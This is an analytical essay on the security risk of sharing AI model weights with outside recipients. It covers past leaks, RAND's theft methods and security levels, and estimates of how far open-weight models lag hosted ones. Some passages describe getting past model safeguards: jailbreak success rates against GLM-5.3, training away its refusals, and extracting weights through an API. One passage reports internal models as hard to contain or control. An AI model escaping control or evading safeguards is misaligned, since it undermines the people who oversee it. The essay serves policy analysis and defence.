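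Holders' risks may also be linked. For example, several might use the same storage software, so that one flaw exposes them all. The 63% in the table depends heavily on the assumption that the risks are independent. If the hundred holders could only leak together, the chance of a leak would stay at 1% a year, and if no two could leak in the same year, it would reach 100%. The weakest holder matters however the risks are linked, because the chance of at least one leak can't be lower than the chance at the riskiest holder.

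An attacker who can't get into the provider's systems may look for a recipient with worse defences. A small recruitment firm may have had nothing a serious thief wanted until it received the weights, so its record of avoiding break-ins is a poor guide to how safe the weights will be there.

The provider can reduce the risk by lending the weights for a shorter time. If each of ten outside examiners has a 1% risk of a leak per year, and they all delete every copy after two weeks, their combined risk is about 0.4%. This assumes the risk is the same every week. It may well be higher at the start, when a new model attracts the most interest, as the speed of the LLaMA leak suggests.

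### LLaMA, miqu and NovelAI

Meta shared LLaMA with researchers it approved case by case. On 3 March 2023, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The weights spread through BitTorrent, where users download files from one another, so there is no central copy to remove. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that someone proposed adding the download link to Meta's own page on the code-sharing site GitHub. Meta said that some people had tried to get round the approval process, but it did not publicly name the source.

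That June, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, what it had done to stop the model from spreading and whether it had considered offering an API instead. The senators put "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known the model would spread. Their argument was reasonable, since Meta had sent ordinary copies of a model that many people wanted to a group of outsiders. Meta defended its approach as a balance between responsibility and openness, and in July it published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

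The second case involved a Mistral model that became known as **miqu**, which Mistral had given to a few early customers. In January 2024 a compressed, watermarked copy appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an over-enthusiastic employee of one of those customers had leaked it, but he didn't say whether the watermark had helped Mistral trace the leak to that customer. He described it as an old model and, instead of demanding its removal, suggested that the poster might credit Mistral. RAND cites LLaMA and this case when it says that one of the most capable models of its time has irreversibly leaked at least once, and arguably twice.

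**NovelAI** is different because its developer, Anlatan, had not shared the weights with anyone. Anlatan runs NovelAI as a hosted service for writing stories and generating images. In October 2022, it said that someone had broken into its GitHub account and other repositories. The model and some of the company's code then spread online. On 30 November, Anlatan (2022) asked GitHub to remove a project that contained some of its code and linked to the leaked software. It said this was the second time it had caught the same user distributing its model and code, and it listed 23 further copies of the project made by other users. Anlatan had therefore identified an account that was passing on the files, but not necessarily the original thief. It later published the weights of NovelAI's oldest anime model for research and personal use.

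A fourth case is less clear. The image generator Stable Diffusion was reportedly on 4chan before its official release in August 2022, according to the AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn*. Its developers were about to publish the model anyway, so the leak mostly made it available earlier.

Sharing weights can cause leaks, as it did with LLaMA and miqu, whose weights apparently leaked through access that the provider had granted to outsiders. A provider can also lose weights it hasn't shared, as NovelAI did. The thief reached them through the places where the company kept its code, which a provider that shares its weights would still have to protect.

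### Mythos Preview spread without its weights

In April 2026 a similar mix of outsiders and contractors gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) retells Bloomberg's account in the Fortune article *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*. A handful of people in a private chat group got into the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them, who was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one, already had some access. The group guessed the model's online location from what it knew of Anthropic's earlier practices, which hackers had learned about through a breach at the AI training company Mercor. When Bloomberg reported this two weeks later, the group was still using the model, though apparently not for cyberattacks.

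None of these reports says that anyone obtained the weights, despite the word "leaked" in the headline. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a contractor's systems and had found no evidence that the activity went beyond them or affected its own systems, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that the incident "was bound to happen". About 40 companies had access, which he thought probably meant thousands of people, and he expected each addition to increase the risk. This is the reasoning used in the calculation above, applied to accounts instead of copies. Lindner also said that China must already have got in, but his only evidence was how easily this group had done so.

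Anthropic could close the account or move the model, leaving the group with only the answers it had saved, though these might be enough to copy some of the model's abilities. If one of the 40 companies had held the weights and a contractor had copied them, Anthropic could not have cut off access to the copy. A provider that expects many people to have access therefore has a good reason to host the model, even if it expects its access controls to fail occasionally.

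Two earlier lapses at Anthropic also did not expose the weights, as far as anyone has reported. In March, a packaging error led the company to publish about 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). Fortune had first learned of Mythos from details that another lapse left in a publicly accessible database, as Quiroz-Gutierrez recalls.

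These lapses are weak evidence that Anthropic guards its weights better than its other secrets, because neither involved an attempt to steal the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. This knowledge is spread across source code, documents and people's heads, and a brief conversation can reveal some of it, whereas the weights are a single digital object that a company can lock up. The weights become harder to protect with each copy the company sends out.

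### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

In its 2024 report, RAND lists 38 ways in which an attacker could steal weights or advance towards stealing them, and sorts them into nine groups:

- running unauthorised code
- misusing existing credentials
- breaking the access control system itself
- going round the main security system
- attacks specific to AI, such as copying a model through its answers
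- unusual access to data or networks, for example by eavesdropping
- physical access
- attacks through suppliers
- recruiting, bribing or threatening people

Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real organisations, though not necessarily against AI companies. Some are cheap. For example, anyone can buy a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Defending against one method does little to stop the others, so a bribed administrator can still steal the weights from a recipient with excellent encryption.

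One of several methods especially relevant to shared weights is to look for an additional copy that is less secure than the main one. RAND's examples include backups of Uber's user data that hackers found in a less protected system, and an unencrypted memory stick with Heathrow Airport's security plans that an employee dropped in the street. Those copies existed through carelessness or for convenience, whereas restricted sharing creates additional copies on purpose. The shared copies are less secure than the provider's unless the recipients protect them equally well.

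Suppliers are another weak point. Hackers believed to be based in China used a subcontractor's credentials to steal the personnel records of millions of US government employees. A hospital that receives a model's weights may rely on one company to manage its servers and another to run its backups, and the model's provider may have vetted neither.

Attackers can also trick people into helping them. RAND points out that a spy can hide who he works for and invent a cause that suits the target's beliefs. A researcher who thinks powerful models should be public might hand over the weights to someone posing as an activist. The provider can screen its own employees for such risks but has much less influence over whom a university hires.

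### Which security level a recipient could meet

RAND also describes five security levels, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the one below. Each level includes the requirements of the lower ones.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of its requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access controls, logs, encryption and login with more than a password |
| 2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers; tests by an outside security firm; qualified staff on call at all hours |
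| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No direct reading of the weights; no machines shared with other organisations; at most 20 people able to make copies |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing; four independent layers of security |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from outside networks, except for the copies in use; eight independent layers |

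RAND offers these levels as rough benchmarks, not as a certification. Its experts largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed more about the higher ones. In 2024, RAND thought level 5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

A recruitment firm could probably reach level 1 by renting machines from a large cloud company and using the standard protections properly. Level 2 would be difficult because the firm would have to pay for outside tests and have security specialists available day and night, possibly through a contractor. It would also have to stop staff from keeping the weights on laptops or as ordinary files on any convenient disk, which is how people usually store a model they have downloaded. A bank may already take most of these measures to protect its customers' money.

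Even level 2 isn't designed to stop insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for an organisation at that level. One of Meta's approved researchers may have leaked LLaMA, and Mensch says a customer's employee leaked miqu. A recipient would need something closer to level 3 to protect itself against leaks like these.

Few ordinary recipients could meet that level. It rules out the shared cloud machines on which a small firm would normally run a model, and it bars outside services from accessing the weights. Even authorised users are not allowed to read the weights directly, because anyone who can read them can copy them. This is a serious obstacle for a university group that wants to study how the model works, because popular software for such research gives users full access.

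RAND suggests two ways to let university researchers examine a model properly while making it much harder to take a copy. They could run any code they like on a server that limits how much data leaves it, or work freely with the weights on an isolated computer, in a room where nobody may bring in or take out electronic devices. The second option is more flexible but costs more and is hard to provide for many people. Most universities would need money from the provider or a government to build either one.

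Limiting how many people can copy the weights gets harder as more organisations receive them. If ten recipients each allowed 20 people to copy the weights, 200 outsiders could do so, in addition to the provider's own staff. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to the low tens. Others thought such a drastic cut unnecessary or unworkable. If the first group is right, a provider can't safely share unlocked weights with more than a very small number of organisations.

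A locked copy runs in a protected area of the recipient's hardware, so a recipient's weak security could matter less. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured this technology, called confidential computing, as the next step in protecting weights, but in mid-2024 RAND judged it not yet ready for regular use. Companies such as Fortanix now sell products based on it, but a locked copy still doesn't suit a laboratory that needs to look inside the model.

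There is little direct evidence about how secure recipients are. RAND says in newer work that most leading developers might already take the measures it recommends at the lower levels for protecting algorithmic insights. But those developers are among the richest technology companies in the world, so the same can't be assumed of the firms and universities that receive their models. A typical recipient is probably at level 1 or 2, though a nuclear weapons laboratory such as Los Alamos is an exception.

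The levels are also two years old, and attackers had much weaker AI tools when RAND's experts judged what each kind of attacker could do. Anyone can now download GLM-5.3, which completed several multi-stage attacks in Irregular's tests. If such models let a small criminal group do what once took a large one, level 2 will stop fewer attackers than RAND expected. Recipients can use the same models to find their own weaknesses, but they need staff who know how to fix them.

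### How far the record can be trusted

One objection is that very few restricted models are known to have leaked. LLaMA and miqu are the two clear cases among models that providers shared, and both leaked more than two years ago. Companies have presumably given weights to many other customers and researchers without any sign of a leak. Nobody publishes a count of these arrangements, so the leak rate is unknown. Two leaks from 20 recipients would be alarming, but two from 20,000 would suggest that the 1% in the calculation is far too high.

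The true number of leaks could be higher than the known number, perhaps much higher, because the public may never learn of some thefts. People who want to make a model public post it openly, but a spy or a competitor keeps quiet about a theft. According to RAND, most advanced attackers stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them, and several national security experts said that the public never hears about the vast majority of attacks by the best-resourced states.

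But undetected theft doesn't necessarily strengthen the case against sharing. Spies may go straight to the provider, which holds its newest models and the knowledge of how to make them, and those thefts would be missing from the record too. The known cases may also exaggerate the share of leaks that come from recipients, because enthusiasts who receive a model are more likely than spies to post it online. The main reason to think sharing raises the risk is therefore that an extra copy gives a thief another chance without removing any of the old ones. The known cases confirm that leaks can happen this way, but there are no grounds in them for estimating how often.

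Another objection is that hosted weights are also kept in several places. Anthropic, for example, sells access to Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, and any provider with customers around the world needs copies in several data centres. If a cloud company's machines hold the weights, its staff and suppliers could also leak them. Comparing one hosted copy with a hundred shared ones therefore exaggerates the added risk of sharing.

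The comparison still favours hosting if the cloud companies are much better at security than the recipients. Suppose a provider and three cloud companies each have a 0.5% chance of a leak in a year, and that these chances are independent. The combined risk is about 2.0%. Adding one equally careful recipient raises it to 2.5%, which a provider might reasonably accept in return for a thorough outside examination. Adding 20 ordinary firms at 2% each raises it to about 35%. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but they show why the provider should decide on each recipient separately. It can require a cloud company to use dedicated machines and let nobody read the weights, and can check that the company complies. This would be hard to do at 20 small firms, and most of them could use an API instead.

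## How much harm a leak adds

A criminal who gets hold of leaked weights gains little if a better model is already free to download. The harm a leak does therefore depends on what it lets people do that they couldn't do before. Kapoor and colleagues call this difference marginal risk. They proposed six steps for assessing it in published models, and the same steps work for a leak:

1. Name the threat: who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how.
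2. Establish how much of this harm people already cause without the model.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the harm, given those risks and defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition, perhaps with the help of AI.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two threats. They found that open-weight models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had free tools for this, the researchers knew of no case in which criminals had succeeded with an open model, and defenders could run the same searches on their own systems. But they found that the models added considerable risk in fake sexual images of real people. Users could fine-tune an image generator on a particular person, get round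 its guardrails and run it on a laptop, and there were already victims.

The finding on software flaws was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that stronger models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The models of 2026 have put the second assumption in doubt even without a leak. A leak of the best hosted model would put the first in doubt too.

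### A leaked model that is behind the public ones

Suppose a bank's copy of a two-year-old model leaks, and anyone can already download a better one. A fraudster who wants convincing emails would choose the better one, so the leak adds almost nothing to fraud. But "better" has to mean better at the task in question. A mediocre general model trained on specialised laboratory data might beat every public model at one dangerous task, and its average benchmark score wouldn't show this.

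Other harms don't depend on how capable the model is. If the recruitment firm's fine-tuned model leaks, people may be able to extract traces of the CVs it was trained on. An applicant could also use the weights to search for wording that earns a high score from the firm's tool. The firm can stop applicants from exploiting the leaked weights this way by switching to another model, but it can't make their data private again.

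### A leaked model that is ahead of them

A leak is much more serious if the model is far better than any public one at breaking into computer networks, and the harm depends partly on who gets it. If someone posts the weights online, many criminals can try them, but so can defenders, and everyone knows about the danger. If a foreign intelligence service steals them secretly, fewer attackers have them, but defenders get no warning. The service probably already had skilled hackers, so the model might mainly let it run more operations at once.

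Anyone who uses the hosted version for an attack has to get past its filters and leaves a record. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that these records had deterred attackers, because a provider that later discovered the attackers could expose their methods and targets. On this view, a weaker model that criminals run privately can be more dangerous than a stronger one that its provider constantly monitors.

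Saxe probably overrated GLM-5.2, relying on users who thought it was as good as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, or nearly as good. In US government tests of building attacks from known flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, while GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%. But the argument about records is sound, so a leaked model should be compared with the best model people can already run in private. A leaked frontier model would give attackers the same privacy and more ability.

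### The provider's own loss

A leak can hurt the provider badly and hardly matter to anyone else. When NovelAI's image model leaked in 2022, its developer lost exclusive use of a product it charged for, but people could already download Stable Diffusion, another image generator. A leak could also harm others more than the provider, because a retired model may earn nothing yet still be better at cyberattacks than any public model.

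Much of what the provider loses from a leak goes to customers, who no longer have to pay for access. The loss still matters if it leaves the provider less able or less willing to fund research. But a company has a much stronger incentive to protect a model that earns money than a retired one that is still dangerous. A regulator that relied on commercial motives to keep weights secure could therefore leave dangerous retired models poorly guarded.

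### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

The extra risk from a leaked frontier model lasts until an open-weight model catches up with it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of this lag in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* For each open-weight model, AISI looked for an earlier hosted model with similar results and counted the months between their release dates.

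AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks. A data analyst might manage the easiest, while the eight hardest need an expert. GLM-5.2, published in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

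AISI therefore put the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The 4-to-7-month estimate slightly understates V4-Pro's lag, because V4-Pro did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier itself.

The simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-run bank. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. More importantly, the hosted models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before April 2026, when AISI recorded some of its largest jumps ever with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The estimate measures how long before GLM-5.2 an equally capable hosted model came out, and doesn't predict how long open-weight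 models will take to match the newest hosted ones.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) the same month. It downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers. It also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, but that its overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

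The gap varied a lot by subject. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9%, but scores this close to the maximum leave little room to show a difference. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. Z.ai had rated its model's coding between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a test the model couldn't have seen in training. So developers' own benchmark results can make the gap look smaller than it is.

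In biology, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models. It didn't check whether the answers were right, so the result is better evidence of how readily the model refuses than of how useful it would be to someone making a weapon. Other evidence on biology is also hard to turn into a number of months. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. By 2025, however, several companies were adding safeguards because they had tested their new models and could not rule out that they would meaningfully help novices, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

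A newer estimate puts open-weight models six to seven months behind hosted models in cyber ability, which is at the upper end of AISI's range. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Alexander Barry of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared GLM-5.3 with earlier hosted models in October 2026, using an index that combines several tests. An earlier study by Lyptus Research, in which the newest models tested were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, put the gap at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026, up from its previous estimate of three months.

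| Source | Ability tested | Open-weight models | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2, V4-Pro | 4 to 5 |
| AISI | Attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| CAISI | Overall | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Lyptus Research | Length of cyber tasks | Open-weight models in general | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI | Overall | Best at each time since January 2026 | 4 on average |

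These figures come from different tests, so they can't show whether the gap widened between July and October. Even the same benchmark can give slightly different results for the same model. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, the test of building attacks from known flaws, but a joint assessment with AISI two weeks later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), scored it at 24%.

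An open-weight model may also have caught up with closed models on one part of an attack but not the rest. According to Axios, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at exploiting them.

How much a gap of a few months matters depends on how quickly models improve. Lyptus measures a model's cyber ability by how long the tasks it can handle would take a person, and found that this length had doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, hosted models with a 5.7-month lead could handle tasks about twice as long as open-weight models could. Spending more can make up some of that difference. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, the length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. An attacker who spends more on an open-weight model might similarly surpass what a hosted model does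 on a small budget, though other models may not gain as much from extra spending.

### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

On 29 September 2026, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic argued that trusted defenders were no longer the only people with models like Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself, and anyone could download it. In simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious users could do, though they accepted that defenders would benefit from the model too.

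Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but others support Anthropic's account of what GLM-5.3 can do. CAISI had already found it to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. AsiaOne reports that Irregular's tests gave similar results, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

The comparison of safeguards is less informative because users can train GLM-5.3's refusals away. Stronger refusals would have stopped only people who lacked the skill to remove them or didn't bother. Most of the added risk comes from publishing a model this capable, and Z.ai could have avoided that only by keeping the weights private.

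Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wants the United States to develop more open models, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei is more cautious. Both have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Anthropic sells hosted access. Elizabeth Seger, whose 2023 paper with Dreksler argued against publishing the most dangerous models, said the clearest argument for open ones is that they keep power from concentrating in a few hands. That is a reason to accept some risk, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's estimate of the risk is wrong. Kapoor and colleagues likewise warn that their six steps don't weigh benefits against harm, so the steps can't settle whether to publish a model.

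### What outsiders can copy from a hosted model

A provider that never shares its model's weights can still lose some of what makes the model valuable. A competitor may distil the model by training another model on its answers, as Moonshot allegedly did with Fable 5.

Distillation copies only the behaviour that the competitor's questions bring out. The competitor also needs its own model and computers to train it on, and the result may be worse than the original. If the host's filters block questions about, say, attacking a power grid, the competitor gets few good answers to learn from, though its model may pick up general skills that help with such tasks. The host can also notice the traffic and close the accounts. Stolen weights contain everything the model learned, including what the filters blocked, and they work as soon as the thief has suitable machines.

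In 2024, Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that outsiders could recover some of a model's weights through an API. A language model's last layer turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The researchers combined API features that revealed information about these scores to work out the list's length and then reconstruct the layer, apart from an ambiguity about how its coordinates were arranged. This cost less than $20 for two small OpenAI models, and they estimated it would cost under $2,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers warned them.

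The last layer is a small part of a large model. If it maps a list of 10,000 numbers to a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, it has two billion weights, or 0.2% of a trillion-weight model. Nobody could run the model with only those weights. The attack mattered more because it proved that an API can reveal things its provider meant to keep secret.

If open-weight models keep up partly through distillation, hosting alone doesn't preserve the whole lead, and stricter limits on bulk use might lengthen it. It is hard to tell how much distillation contributes, because Chinese developers also have capable researchers and publish much of their own work.

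### What a few months are worth

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, defends the view that a leak mostly brings forward what will soon be public. Lambert had written a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had accidentally become an open-weight model in April. Lambert thought attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends. The evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and that little had visibly changed more than a month after its release.

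Then a wave of critical software flaws came to light, which some people called Black October. Lambert mostly stood by the argument but admitted being nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" might understate the cost and hard work of adapting.

The release of GLM-5.3 is a poor test of what an April leak would have done. Its weights came out more than four months after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who had found over 10,000 flaws in important software in the meantime. If September was calm, their work may be part of the reason. A leak in April would have given attackers a comparable model before most of that work had begun. Some attacks in September may also have gone undetected, since successful intruders often stay hidden for a long time.

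The opposing view is that these are the months when defenders most need their lead. AISI describes the gap as preparation time. As an invented example, suppose a hosted model can find 600 serious flaws, and an open-weight model will be able to find the same ones in six months. If defenders repair 100 a month, a leak today exposes all 600, while waiting for the open-weight model exposes none. If they repair ten a month, a leak today still exposes 600, and waiting exposes 540. The leak then does little to change how well prepared defenders are, but it still gives attackers six extra months.

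Finding flaws therefore helps only if the repairs reach people in time. Ament, Edelman and Barry tested this with Firefox in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026). Mozilla, which develops Firefox, publishes fixes before users receive them in an update, so an attacker can study a fix in the meantime to learn what was wrong. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. As Lambert points out, a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious website. But the experiment suggests that a defender who finds and fixes more flaws also gives attackers more hints, unless the updates go out quickly.

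Defenders can use open-weight models too, as Hugging Face did when it used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in at the company. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

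For cyberattacks, the case for protecting those months is the stronger one as long as defenders have the better model and are repairing the flaws it finds. Saxe complained that too few defenders had it. The hospital benefits much less if the provider keeps the better model to itself or shares it with only a few large companies. Time also helps less against harms that nobody can patch. With six months' notice of a better generator of fake sexual images, websites could improve their detection, but victims would have few new ways to protect themselves.

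### Stronger models inside the companies

All the estimates of the gap start from a hosted model's release date, so they leave out any time the company had the model before releasing it. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in tests. It also reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely.

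The report gives no measurements, and "far more powerful" could mean many things. Companies also benefit when people believe they have something extraordinary in reserve, though they gain little from seeming unable to control it. The basic claim is plausible, since a company has to finish and test a model before selling it, and Anthropic has already restricted models because of their capabilities.

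If an internal model is three months from release, and open-weight models usually take another six months to catch up with a released one, its theft would bring that level of ability forward by nine months. The gap might be longer if the company never meant to release the model. Defenders outside the company wouldn't have had access to it, so they would have no head start. If the model was hard to control in the company's tests, people who ran a stolen copy with fewer precautions could cause damage they didn't intend.

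A recipient can leak only what the provider has sent. A university group that leaked a year-old model, for example, would probably add little to what the public can already do. Restricted sharing would not normally expose the weights whose loss would matter most. The provider holds those on its own servers and would need to protect them just as well if it had never shared a model.
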